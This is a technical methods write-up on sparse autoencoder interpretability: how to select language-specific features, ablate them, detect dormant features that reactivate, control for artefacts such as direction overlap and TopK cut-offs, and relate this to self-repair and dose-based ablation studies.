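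This doesn't settle the choice for an ablation, since a feature can help a model answer questions without being specific to the target language. A simple calculation is a better guide. Suppose there are ten languages and a feature averages $a$ on every language except English, where it is zero. With English as the reference, the difference is $a$ for all nine target languages, so this "not English" feature would rank high on every list. With the average of the other languages as the reference, the difference is only $a - 8a/9 = a/9$, so the feature would rank much lower. For a feature that is active only on English, the difference likewise shrinks from $-a$ to $-a/9$.

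In the constructed table, feature C's rank depends heavily on which single language is used as the reference. Compared with Spanish, C has a difference of zero and comes last, but compared with Korean it has a difference of 4.0 and comes second, well ahead of B.

The average is therefore the better default, but it still lets through features that two related languages share. A stricter option is to subtract the highest average among the other languages. That gives C a score of zero in any comparison that includes Spanish.

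Differences in script can distort any of these comparisons. When Wang and Koehn rewrote Chinese questions in Latin letters, the three features they had selected for Chinese kept between 0.3% and 42% of their average activation, depending on the feature and the benchmark. The rewriting also changed how the text splits into tokens, so script may not be the whole explanation. But the drop is consistent with *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which found that units selected for a language mostly track its written form. A feature selected for Korean is therefore worth testing on romanized Korean before it is called "Korean", because if it doesn't fire there, ablating it mainly tests the role of the Korean alphabet.

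### Working from one language

Parallel text is scarce for many languages. *LangFIR*, published in April 2026, needs only sentences in the target language. In place of text in other languages, it uses random tokens from the model's vocabulary, drawing a string of about the same length for each real sentence. Features that fire on these strings presumably respond to things like punctuation and spacing, which carry little information about the language.

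Let $\rho_j^{\mathrm{lang}}$ be the share of real sentences in which feature $j$ fires on at least one token, and $\rho_j^{\mathrm{rand}}$ the same share for random strings. The selected set is

$$S = \{j : \rho_j^{\mathrm{lang}} \ge \tau\} \setminus \{j : \rho_j^{\mathrm{rand}} \ge \tau\}$$

The backslash means "except those in". In the main analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, the team set $\tau = 1$, so a feature had to fire in each of 100 sentences and stay inactive on at least one random string. The filter removed nearly all candidates and usually left fewer than five features per language, which the team ranked by average activation on the target language.

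Without the filter, steering with the remaining features produced the intended language about 18 times less often. The number of selected features was stable for $\tau$ between 0.8 and 1, though the method seems to lose some weaker language features at the top of that range.

The method could in principle pick features that aren't specific to one language. A feature that fires on any coherent text would pass the test for every language, because random strings aren't coherent. *LangFIR* cites earlier work that contrasted sentences with strings of non-words to find units for natural language in general. A feature shared by Spanish and Portuguese would also pass for both.

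The team checked the top feature for each of five languages (English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese). Except for English, each feature was strongly active on its own language and close to zero on the other four. This is reassuring, but no two of these languages are as close as Spanish and Portuguese, and the check provides little evidence about lower-ranked features.

Text in other languages, when available, is a slightly better filter than nonsense text. It raised a combined score for producing the right language and translating well by 0.5 to 0.8 points across three models. Filtering with English text raised the score by 0.7 and 1.0 points on two models but lowered it by 3.3 on the third. The team suggests that English text may remove features that related languages need.

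### Why English is different

The top-ranked English feature in *LangFIR* had an average activation close to zero, even on English text. For every other language tested, the top feature was much stronger than the rest. English also had fewer selected features than the other languages.

The team bases its explanation on evidence that multilingual models rely heavily on English internally. If general concepts are entangled with the model's representation of English, an SAE will have trouble separating English features from the rest, and what is specific to English may be spread thinly over many features. This is supported by the features that the method did not assign to any language, which fired broadly in all five languages but noticeably more strongly on English.

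Andrylie and colleagues offer a related explanation. English dominates the training data of both the model and the SAE, so English features may be more fine-grained and may fire too rarely to pass a minimum rate. In the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, they found one English feature that fired most strongly on conversational text and another that fired most strongly on formal or factual text.

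The random strings could also be partly responsible. If the vocabulary contains a lot of English, most random strings will contain some English words. Suppose, for illustration, that an English feature responds to a fifth of the vocabulary regardless of context. It would fire in $1 - 0.8^{30}$, or 99.9%, of random strings of 30 tokens, and the filter would almost certainly discard it. A French feature that responds to 3% of the vocabulary would fire in only 60% of them and pass the filter. The comparison of filters doesn't test this, because it covered only languages other than English. An easy test would be to rank the same features by the monolinguality score, which uses no random strings. If that ranking turned up a strong English feature, the filter would be responsible for excluding it.

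A list of "English features" from this method can't be treated as equivalent to the French list. Removing features that barely fire leaves the text's representation almost unchanged, so if no silent feature switches on, that isn't evidence about English. Deng and colleagues left English out of their later experiments because it often behaves differently. A study of dormant features could do the same, or report how much of the residual stream each ablation removed.

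### What these methods cannot find

All four methods select features by how strongly or how often they fire on ordinary text. A dormant feature's activation is near zero in every language, so its monolinguality score and its difference from English are both about zero. It also comes nowhere near firing in every French sentence. If it never fires, its entropy is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero.

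Minimum activation rates explicitly exclude dormant features. Verma and colleagues use the same minimums as SAE-LAPE, which require a feature to activate on at least 98% of examples and 10% of tokens in at least one language. If a feature never activates in a million independent tokens, the limit on its activation rate is about three in a million, and the 10% minimum is more than 30,000 times that.

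Researchers can therefore use these methods to choose which features to ablate, but not to find dormant ones. To find dormant features, they have to record every feature in the later layer during the ablation, including those the selection step discarded. They could easily make the mistake of logging only the features with a language label to save disk space.

The ablation also has to happen early enough in the model to leave some layers after it. Wang and Koehn steered the last layer for consistency across models, but an edit there leaves no later layer to reactivate anything. Steering layer 6 of the 48 worked about as well in their validation test. Andrylie and colleagues found most language-specific features in the middle and late layers, while *LangFIR* found the most in the earliest and latest layers. The studies used different models and kinds of SAE, so the best layer needs checking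 for each model.

### How many features to remove

Ablating a single feature disturbs the model least and gives the clearest result if another feature switches on. However, other features for the same language may compensate for the missing one, in which case a negative result means little. The top-ranked feature may also be the wrong one to ablate. Wang and Koehn steered with three features and measured accuracy on XCOPA after leaving out each one in turn. Leaving out the first lowered accuracy by 0.25 percentage points on average, the second by 1.25 and the third by 0.39. The effect varied widely between languages. Without the first feature, accuracy rose by 10.5 points in Estonian and fell by 7.25 in Thai. These figures come from strengthening features, not removing them, but they show that a large difference in activation doesn't guarantee a large effect.

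Published ablations most commonly remove the top two features. Deng and colleagues and *LangFIR* both did this and found that it harmed prediction mainly in the target language. Removing two features handles the simplest kind of redundancy, but the second feature may belong partly to a neighbouring language, as in the French and Spanish case, or hardly fire at all. The size of the ablation also varies by language. If the second French feature is nearly as strong as the first and the second Thai feature is negligible, the French ablation is much larger.

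The third option is to remove every feature above a cut-off. This is most likely to remove most of the language's representation, and the sets need not be huge. The 540 features that Andrylie and colleagues selected average 36 per language across all 16 layers, or just over two per layer. But the number varies by language, and a fixed activation cut-off will select fewer features for languages with generally weaker activations. A low cut-off also includes more features for shared content. Subtracting more vectors does more damage to the activation, and that damage alone can switch on a silent feature.

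Because sets of different sizes fail in different ways, it makes sense to ablate nested sets: the top feature, then the top two, then all those above the cut-off. The researcher should choose the sets in advance, using different sentences from those in the ablation, as *LangFIR* did with two separate groups of 100. A silent feature that switches on when the second French feature is ablated, and stays on as the set grows, is a good candidate for further tests. One that switches on only with the largest set could still be real, but damage from the ablation is then a more likely explanation.

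## Running the ablation and measuring which features switch on

The researcher runs the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the chosen features removed, and compares every later feature between the two runs. The results are hard to interpret because a silent feature can switch on without any later part of the model responding to the ablation. This can happen because the feature's direction overlaps with that of a removed feature, or because the removal frees a place among the features that a TopK rule keeps active.

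### The procedure

Let $l$ be the layer of the ablation and $m$ a later layer with its own SAE.

1. Run the model on the text without an edit. Encode the residual stream at layer $m$ and save the pre-activation $p_j(t)$ and activation $f_j(t)$ of every feature $j$ at every token $t$.
2. Run the model on the same text again. At layer $l$, encode the stream and subtract the contributions of the features in $S$ at each token.
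3. Let the remaining layers run on the edited stream.
4. Encode the new stream at layer $m$ with the same SAE, and save $p_j^S(t)$ and $f_j^S(t)$.
5. Subtract the clean values from the edited ones, feature by feature and token by token.
6. List the features that stay below $\varepsilon$ in the clean runs in every language and exceed $\tau$ in the edited run on the stated share of tokens.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with control sets.

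The runs with and without the ablation need to use the same text. If the model writes its own continuation, the two runs soon contain different words, and a feature may switch on only because it responds to one of the new ones. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) applied their edit at every token except the first, where massive activations are common.

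When the ablation edits only layer $l$, the features in $S$ have the same activations in both runs because nothing before that layer has changed. When it edits several layers, their activations differ from the second edited layer onwards, so researchers have to state whether they subtracted the clean activations or the new ones.

One SAE with 16,384 features produces about 490 million pre-activations per run on 30,000 tokens, so saving them all takes a lot of space. It's enough to save each feature's highest value and the number of tokens on which it exceeds each threshold, then run the text again for the few candidate features.

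The closest published version of this procedure adds a feature instead of removing one. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added a feature's decoder direction to the last token of short texts, encoded a later layer (layer 16 after an edit at layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B), and subtracted the clean activations from the edited ones. But Duan measured only a fixed panel of later features that fire frequently, which excludes dormant features, and counted any change larger than 0.05 in either direction.

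Gradients can't predict which dormant features an ablation will switch on, because they only show how each later activation responds to a tiny edit. A feature below its threshold has an activation of zero and stays at zero after a tiny edit, so its gradient and predicted change are both zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, instead predicted the change in every pre-activation and then reapplied the selection rule. For one feature removed from a small Pythia model, this reduced the median error from 74% to 12% of the size of the true change, but when Li removed all 16 active features at once, it did slightly worse than the gradient method. There is little reason not to run the model again and measure the changes directly, since this was also faster, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 edits compared with 10.3 for Li's prediction.

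### Ways to remove a feature

The basic edit subtracts each feature's own contribution, $f_i d_i$, and leaves the reconstruction error in place. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which studies image models, derives it by decoding the features twice, before and after multiplying feature $i$ by a factor $\gamma$, and adding only the difference to the original activation:

$$h' = h + \big[D(f') - D(f)\big] = h + (\gamma - 1)\, f_i\, d_i$$

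Here $D$ is the decoder, $f$ is the original activations, and $f'$ is the changed activations. The decoder's offset cancels, and the formula does not include the reconstruction error. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature completely.

A cruder edit passes $D(f')$ to the next layer. This removes the reconstruction error along with the feature, so a silent feature might switch on because the error is missing. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in the main analysis of *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by replacing the activation with its reconstruction in both runs. This makes the comparison fair, but neither run is ordinary because both lack the error. Dormancy describes how a feature behaves in ordinary runs, so a search for dormant features should keep the error, as the same team did when they tested whether sets of features mattered for a task.

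Projection, the directional ablation that Deng and colleagues used, removes everything along the feature's direction. If $d_i$ has length 1 and $e$ is the reconstruction error, the amount it removes is

$$d_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{k \neq i} f_k\,(d_i \cdot d_k) + d_i \cdot (b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e)$$

Only the first term belongs to feature $i$. The other terms can be large, and they don't vanish when the feature is silent.

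Two milder edits replace the feature's activation with another value instead of zero. Mean replacement uses a fixed average $r$. Resampling uses the value $g$ that the same feature has on a token from another text.

The table compares the four edits in a constructed example. A French feature fires at 6 on a French token and at 0 on a Korean one. On both tokens, the rest of the stream contributes 2 along $d_i$. The feature averages 0.5 on languages other than French, and its value on the resampled token is 0.

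| Edit | New stream | Amount removed from the French token | Amount removed from the Korean token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | $h - f_i d_i$ | 6 | 0 |
| Projection | $h - (d_i \cdot h)\, d_i$ | 8 | 2 |
| Mean replacement | $h - (f_i - r)\, d_i$ | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Resampling | $h - (f_i - g)\, d_i$ | 6 | 0 |

Projection changes the Korean token even though the French feature is inactive on it, so a feature that switches on in Korean text under projection may have nothing to do with French. Projecting out several features one at a time can also reintroduce a component along a direction already removed. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.3, and after the researcher removes the first, the stream still has 5 units along the second. Removing those 5 units leaves −1.5 units along the first direction. To avoid this, the researcher has to remove the whole plane that the two directions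 span.

For a feature specific to one language, mean replacement works better with the feature's average over the other languages. A French feature that fires at about 6 on every French token also averages about 6 on French text, so replacing its value with that average changes almost nothing.

Resampling from Korean text is nearly the same as subtracting the French features, because they rarely fire on Korean text and so the resampled values are mostly zeros. The resulting activation is still unnatural because it contains French words and grammar without the language features for either French or Korean. Adding the Korean features would make it more natural, but a silent feature that then switches on might be responding to that addition.

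Subtraction is the best main edit, because it removes only what the SAE attributes to the chosen features. The others are useful as checks.

### Overlapping directions

The most basic artefact appears before any later layer has run. Suppose a feature with decoder direction $d$ fires at $a$, and another feature in the same SAE has encoder direction $w$ and offset $b$. After subtracting $a\,d$ from the stream, the other feature's pre-activation is

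$$p' = w \cdot (h - a\,d - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b = p - a\,(w \cdot d)$$

If $w \cdot d$ is negative, the pre-activation rises. In a constructed example with $a = 6$, $w \cdot d = -0.3$, an original pre-activation of 0.2 and a threshold of 1.0, the new pre-activation is $0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0$, so the feature fires. This change comes from the geometry alone, before the model does any further computation.

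Some negative overlaps are probably useful to the SAE. If French text tends to push the stream slightly towards an unrelated feature, the encoder can keep that feature off by giving French a negative weight. Removing the French feature removes this correction but leaves the push from the rest of the French text.

The shifts add up over a set, so small overlaps can matter together. Removing ten features that each fire at 3 and have an overlap of −0.05 raises the pre-activation by 1.5. This is another reason to distrust a feature that switches on only when the largest set is ablated.

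In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that many features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions. This is an extreme form of overlap, in which the two features represent opposite directions along one line. If one fires at 6, removing it raises the other's pre-activation by about 6. But if the offsets are small, the other feature started at about −6, so it ends up near zero and may well stay off. Because a large rise in pre-activation doesn't always switch a feature on, it's worth recording both the rise and whether the feature reactivates.

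### Free places in a TopK dictionary

In a TopK SAE, a feature can switch on with no change in its pre-activation. Suppose $k = 3$ and the four highest pre-activations are 5.0, 4.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The feature at 1.9 is off. If the ablation lowers the top feature's pre-activation to zero, the feature at 1.9 enters the top three, and its activation jumps from 0 to 1.9.

Li measured how often an ablation changes which features are active, using five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Each pair covers two consecutive layers. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The nearest inactive feature was typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below the cut-off. When the selection changed, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations. Their activations typically changed about 6 to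 10 times as much as their pre-activations.

Most of the features that switched on presumably also fire on other text, so few of them would count as dormant. In a TopK dictionary, it is close to normal for a new feature to appear after an ablation.

In two ReLU SAEs, by contrast, removing a feature pushed at least one other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the change, because ReLU activations rise gradually from zero. JumpReLU SAEs fall in between because they don't fix the number of active features, but their activations still jump at the threshold.

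The remedy for TopK is to keep the cut-off from the clean run. In the example, that cut-off is 2.0, so the feature at 1.9 stays off unless its own pre-activation rises. Li's predictions for the main Pythia pair had a median error of 52% of the size of the true change with the old cut-off, compared with 3% when the cut-off could move. Much of the reshuffling therefore seems to come from the cut-off moving.

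A newly active feature may also correspond to very little in the model. In the TopK pairs, the features that switched on or off implied a change in the residual stream 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. In a test of subject-verb agreement, the features that switched on accounted for only 8% of the ablation's effect.

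A simple check is whether the stream moved along a feature's decoder direction by about as much as the feature's activation rose. If the activation rose from 0 to 2.0 but the stream moved by only 0.1, the SAE is probably just using different features to encode almost the same stream activation.

### Direct and indirect changes

Overlap causes trouble in later layers too, because a vector subtracted from the residual stream at layer $l$ is still missing at layer $m$. The total change in the stream is

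$$\Delta h_m = -\sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i + \sum_{r=l+1}^{m} (\Delta A_r + \Delta M_r)$$

where $\Delta A_r$ and $\Delta M_r$ are the changes in what layer $r$'s attention and feed-forward (MLP) blocks add to the stream. Multiplying by the encoder direction $w_j$ of a feature in the later SAE gives the change in its pre-activation:

$$\Delta p_j = \underbrace{-\sum_{i \in S} f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{r=l+1}^{m} w_j \cdot (\Delta A_r + \Delta M_r)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

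The direct part of the change is the same overlap artefact, which the residual stream carries forward. The indirect part comes from later components whose output the ablation has changed.

The split is exact because a pre-activation is a weighted sum of the SAE's input plus a constant. It stops being exact if the SAE rescales each token separately, for example by dividing the activation by its norm, because the ablation then changes the divisor. A fixed scale, like the one in the SAEs that Li trained, keeps the split exact.

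In another constructed example, a later feature has a pre-activation of −0.4 and a threshold of 1.0. The direct part adds 0.6 and the indirect part adds 1.4, so the new value is 1.6 and the feature fires. The direct part alone would have raised the value only to 0.2, while the indirect part alone would have raised it exactly to the threshold. The later layers therefore contributed most of the increase, but the overlap brought the feature clearly above the threshold.

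A researcher can calculate the direct part for every later feature from the clean run alone, and list the features that it would switch on by itself. These features may still be of interest, since the model's own components could respond to the same direction, but their activation is not evidence that any component responded.

Tokens on which none of the removed features fire are especially useful. Subtraction has no direct effect at these tokens, so any change there must have come through attention from earlier tokens. In a French sentence, such a token might be a number or a name.

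The balance between the two parts probably depends on the layers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed features that each respond to a single vocabulary item, across all the layers of six models. Removing them in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while in late layers it changed the output directly. They measured the output, not later SAE features, but their result suggests that an ablation shortly before the recorded layer will produce mostly direct changes.

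The indirect part can also vary a lot between texts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and found that the effect on the output rarely had a consistent direction, even though they always removed a vector pointing the same way. An average over all tokens could hide a strong reactivation in one kind of sentence, so the results should include both the average and the spread.

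Removing features can also change other features indirectly through normalization, largely regardless of what the removed features represent. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, often with a step called RMSNorm, so removing a large vector changes the scale of everything that is left. Sun and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B whose removal made the model's predictions more certain, but the effect shrank considerably when they held the RMSNorm scale at its original value. Repeating the ablation with the scales fixed at their values from the unablated run would show how much of a reactivation comes from rescaling.

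### Control sets

An indirect change could still be a general effect of damaging the model. The usual test is to remove a random set of features and check whether the same silent feature switches on.

This test is too easy to pass if the random control features match the tested features only in number. *Decodability is Not Causality* compared features that influenced a model's true-or-false answers with equal numbers of random features. Removing the influential features changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing the random ones changed 1%. But the random ablations also left the model's predictions almost unchanged. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, most randomly chosen features are inactive on any given token, so subtracting them removes almost nothing.

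Hoang and colleagues used stricter controls. For each set of features they tested, they drew 20 random sets of the same size, with similar firing rates and average activations. In one test, Gemma 2 2B had to translate single words after seeing a few examples. Removing 14 features of a TopK SAE cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 72.9%, while removing the control sets left it at 98.2% on average. The difference is hard to attribute to the number of features removed or how strongly they activate.

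Well-matched control features may be scarce for language features, because few other features fire so strongly on nearly every French token. A researcher can instead match the length of the vector that each edit removes. If the French set removes a vector of length 8 and a control set removes one of length 4, subtracting the control's contribution twice makes the lengths equal. But this leaves the control features with negative contributions, which never occur in a normal run, so the unscaled control is worth reporting too.

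The length of an edit is only a rough guide to the damage it does. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature barely changed this probability, while removing another raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as long. They chose the example afterwards as an illustration, but it shows why a single control set isn't enough.

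Control sets should also exclude features that help reconstruct the first principal component. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such features in each dictionary they trained. These features made up about 1% of live features but accounted for 2 to 66 times that share of the total ablation damage. Including a few of them in the control sets could make the French ablation look harmless by comparison.

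Reporting the size of the edit helps readers judge the result. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the influential features took away 5.7% of the stream's length on average and shifted the model's predictions by 0.11 nats, a standard unit for the difference between two probability distributions. If a French ablation removes 40% of the stream's length, damage becomes a much more plausible explanation for any features that switch on.

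Subtraction, mean replacement and resampling serve as further controls. A feature that switches on under all three is a stronger candidate than one that switches on only under projection, where the contributions of other features may be causing the activation. Varying the ablation strength is another option.

Repeating the search with a different family of SAEs also makes sense, because Cho and colleagues found that the effects of removing a feature differed more between SAE families than between sizes within a family. In one family, Llama Scope, the affected token returned to within twice its original rank in 96% to 98% of cases, which suggests that other features carried much the same information.

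### Correcting for thousands of tests

A search tests every feature in a later SAE, so some will pass by chance. If the researcher tests 16,384 features at $p = 0.05$ and none responds specifically to the French ablation, about 819 will still pass. Across ten later layers, about 8,190 will. Testing only the features that were silent in the clean runs produces far fewer false positives. If the 39 unclassified Tiny Aya features were the only silent ones, we would expect about two.

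The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 16,384 features, each needs a $p$-value below about 3 in a million. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues used to select features, is less strict. It sorts the $N$ $p$-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no larger than $0.05\,r/N$, where $r$ is its place in the order. It then accepts every feature up to that point. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted features at or below 5%.

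The control sets can be used to compute $p$-values. If a feature rises more under the French ablation than under any of 20 control ablations, its $p$-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is the lowest $p$-value possible with 20 sets, so no feature could pass the Bonferroni threshold for the whole dictionary. Passing it would take about 328,000 control sets.

A better solution is to record only the largest reactivation of any silent feature in each ablation, measured relative to that feature's threshold. If the largest reactivation under the French ablation exceeds the largest under all 20 controls, the $p$-value of 0.048 applies to the whole search, however many features it covered. This works only if the control sets are well matched to the French set.

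Another solution is to split the text in two, find candidates in one half and test only those in the other. If ten candidates remain, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, and 199 control sets are enough to reach it. *Decodability is Not Causality* used such a split, and the influential features chosen on one half still changed the most answers in the other. For a dormant feature, the halves should contain different documents, since neighbouring sentences often share a topic.

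A $p$-value cannot replace the bound $\tau$. The model is deterministic, and an ablation shifts nearly every pre-activation slightly. With enough text, even a tiny shift becomes statistically significant.

### Activations the SAE has never seen

Controls help to rule out general damage to the model, but the SAE may still be inaccurate on the activations that the French ablation produces. It learned its encoder directions and thresholds from normal runs, in which French words nearly always come with French features. The ablation removes those features but leaves the French words in the input, so a threshold that separated signal from noise in normal runs may no longer do so.

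SAE features can fail to carry over even between two kinds of ordinary text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat-formatted data and did not generalise to web text. Edited activations may be even further from ordinary text. When Guo and colleagues steered a model along a feature's direction, almost all of the edit lay outside the space spanned by the differences between the activations they had observed. However, each group contained at most 11 prompts, so those differences could span only 10 dimensions out of thousands, and the result doesn't show that the edited activations are impossible in normal text.

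A quick check is to compare the later SAE's reconstruction error in the clean and edited runs. If the SAE explains 90% of the variance in activations on clean French text but only 60% after the ablation, its features describe the edited run poorly. An unchanged error is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the newly active features keep their usual meaning.

A more thorough test is to train a new SAE on the edited activations. Sun and colleagues used a similar test to check whether features that fire very often are artefacts of SAE training. They took the frequently firing features of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the space spanned by their directions from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the space spanned by an equal number of less active features. They used dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features,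 with a billion tokens of training text.

The SAE trained without that space learned almost no frequently firing features, while the control SAE still learned many. This suggests that these features reflect something in the residual stream, because they should have reappeared if the training method produced them regardless of the data.

The same approach could test a dormant feature, with one change. Sun and colleagues trained the SAE on activations from the same layer they edited, so its training data did not include later layers' responses to the edit. For a dormant feature, the researcher would remove the French features at layer $l$, run the model through to a later layer $m$, and train the new SAE on the activations there. If the new SAE learns a feature that has a similar decoder direction to the dormant feature and fires on the same tokens, the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact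 of the old encoder.

The experiment would need two comparison SAEs, one trained on clean activations and one trained on activations after a matched control ablation. A feature that also appears in the control SAE is probably a general response to damage. Another option is to train a single SAE on a mixture of clean and edited activations, so that one dictionary could describe both runs on the same scale.

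A match would show that the pattern exists in the edited activations, but not that the French features had been suppressing it or that it affects the model's output. Double ablation would test the effect on output. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because many features don't reappear from one training seed to the next. Training several SAEs with different seeds would help, but each would require perhaps a billion tokens.

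## Why removing one component of a model can make another more active

Even when a dormant feature passes all the controls, it isn't obvious why removing one part of a language model should make another more active, since nobody trains these models with parts missing. Researchers have studied this effect since 2022 under the name *self-repair*. Most of them removed whole layers or attention heads (units that copy information from one token position to another), so their results apply only indirectly to SAE features.

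### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues noticed the effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "After Anna and Paul left the café, Paul gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna". A few heads, the *name movers*, copy the right name to the output. When the team removed them, heads in later layers, which the team named *backup name movers*, took over some of the copying.

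Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the backup heads also move names on more general text, even though "backup" suggests a part that sits idle until something breaks. They looked idle because the original test used only one kind of sentence, which is the same mistake as calling a feature dormant after testing it on too narrow a corpus.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes something similar for whole layers. When researchers disabled one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another attention layer had a larger effect. They found this surprising because it protects the model against a kind of damage that never occurs in normal use.

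Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair on ordinary text, removing one head at a time in several families of models. They started from a head's *direct effect*, which is how much its own output adds to the logit (the raw score) of the correct next token. If no later component responded, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text would lower the logit by roughly that amount. Self-repair is the difference:

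$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the effect of removing the head, so the model did better without it.

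### Repair without a new active component

Part of the effect came from the rescaling of the residual stream. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so layer normalization divides what remains by a smaller number and all the other contributions grow. For a head in the last layer, with no later components to respond, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

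where $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. In a constructed example, the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$, not −0.5. A 2% change in scale has made up for more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda checked the divisor for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on every token when they set the head's output to zero, and on 91% of them when they resampled the output instead. On average across many layers and models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough indication. The final rescaling happens after the last layer, so it can partly repair the output without changing any SAE feature.

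Some of the repair came from a component becoming less active. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

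The neurons involved in the repair also changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. If dormant features behave like this, each may reactivate on only a small share of French tokens, and a definition that requires reactivation on a large share would miss them.

Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which many layers can do the same job, each improving on the current guess. The first capable head does the job and writes a signal to the residual stream that it is done. If that head is removed, the stream still contains the signal that the job needs doing, and a later head responds to it. The hypothesis is supported by the finding that backup name movers begin to move names when they receive the residual stream that the earlier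 name movers normally read. However, heads for basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, which counts against it.

### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda saw several causes, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They think the compensating components were already opposing the removed signal in the ordinary run, and the ablation only takes away what they were opposing. Deleting a component can't test this, because comparing the model with and without it gives only two points, which can't distinguish a later unit that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

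They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) whether short factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. They kept the pairs that a model answered correctly, between 478 and 598 per model, and measured the *margin*, the average logit of the right answer words minus that of the wrong ones. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the *core*, accounted for more than half of the margin.

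Let $m$ be the average of a core neuron's activations on a statement and its partner, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement. The team set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the *dose*. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its ordinary value. At 0 it sits halfway between the two statements, and at −1 it takes its partner's value. Doses below −1 exaggerate the swap.

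Any standard ablation fixes the neuron at some value $v$, which corresponds to a dose of $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$ on this scale. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2. The later layers then receive a stronger signal of falsehood than the false statement itself produces, even though the researcher only meant to remove the neuron's contribution.

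The same calculation works for the constructed French feature in the comparison of ablation methods. Along its direction, the stream had 8 units on a French token and 2 on a Korean one, so $m = 5$ and $\Delta = -6$. Subtraction leaves 2 units, a dose of −1. Another reason to prefer subtraction is that projection leaves 0 units, a dose of about −1.67, which is outside the range between French and Korean.

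### The nested intervention and the affine law

To measure what a later component $r$ does at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues used two interventions, one inside the other:

1. Fix the core at dose $\lambda$, run the statement, and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose, measured from the partner's own value, and record the activation of $r$.
3. Run the original statement again with the core still at dose $\lambda$, but give $r$ the activation recorded on the partner.
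4. Subtract the new margin from the margin in step 1.

The result is $E_r(\lambda)$. If it is positive, $r$ supports the right answer at that dose, and if it is negative, $r$ opposes it. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the team found that most components roughly follow a straight line, which they call the *affine law*:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes regardless of the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the answer through $r$. A component with a positive slope is a *relay*, because it passes the signal on. A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, because it opposes the core in the ordinary run and opposes it less as the core's signal fades.

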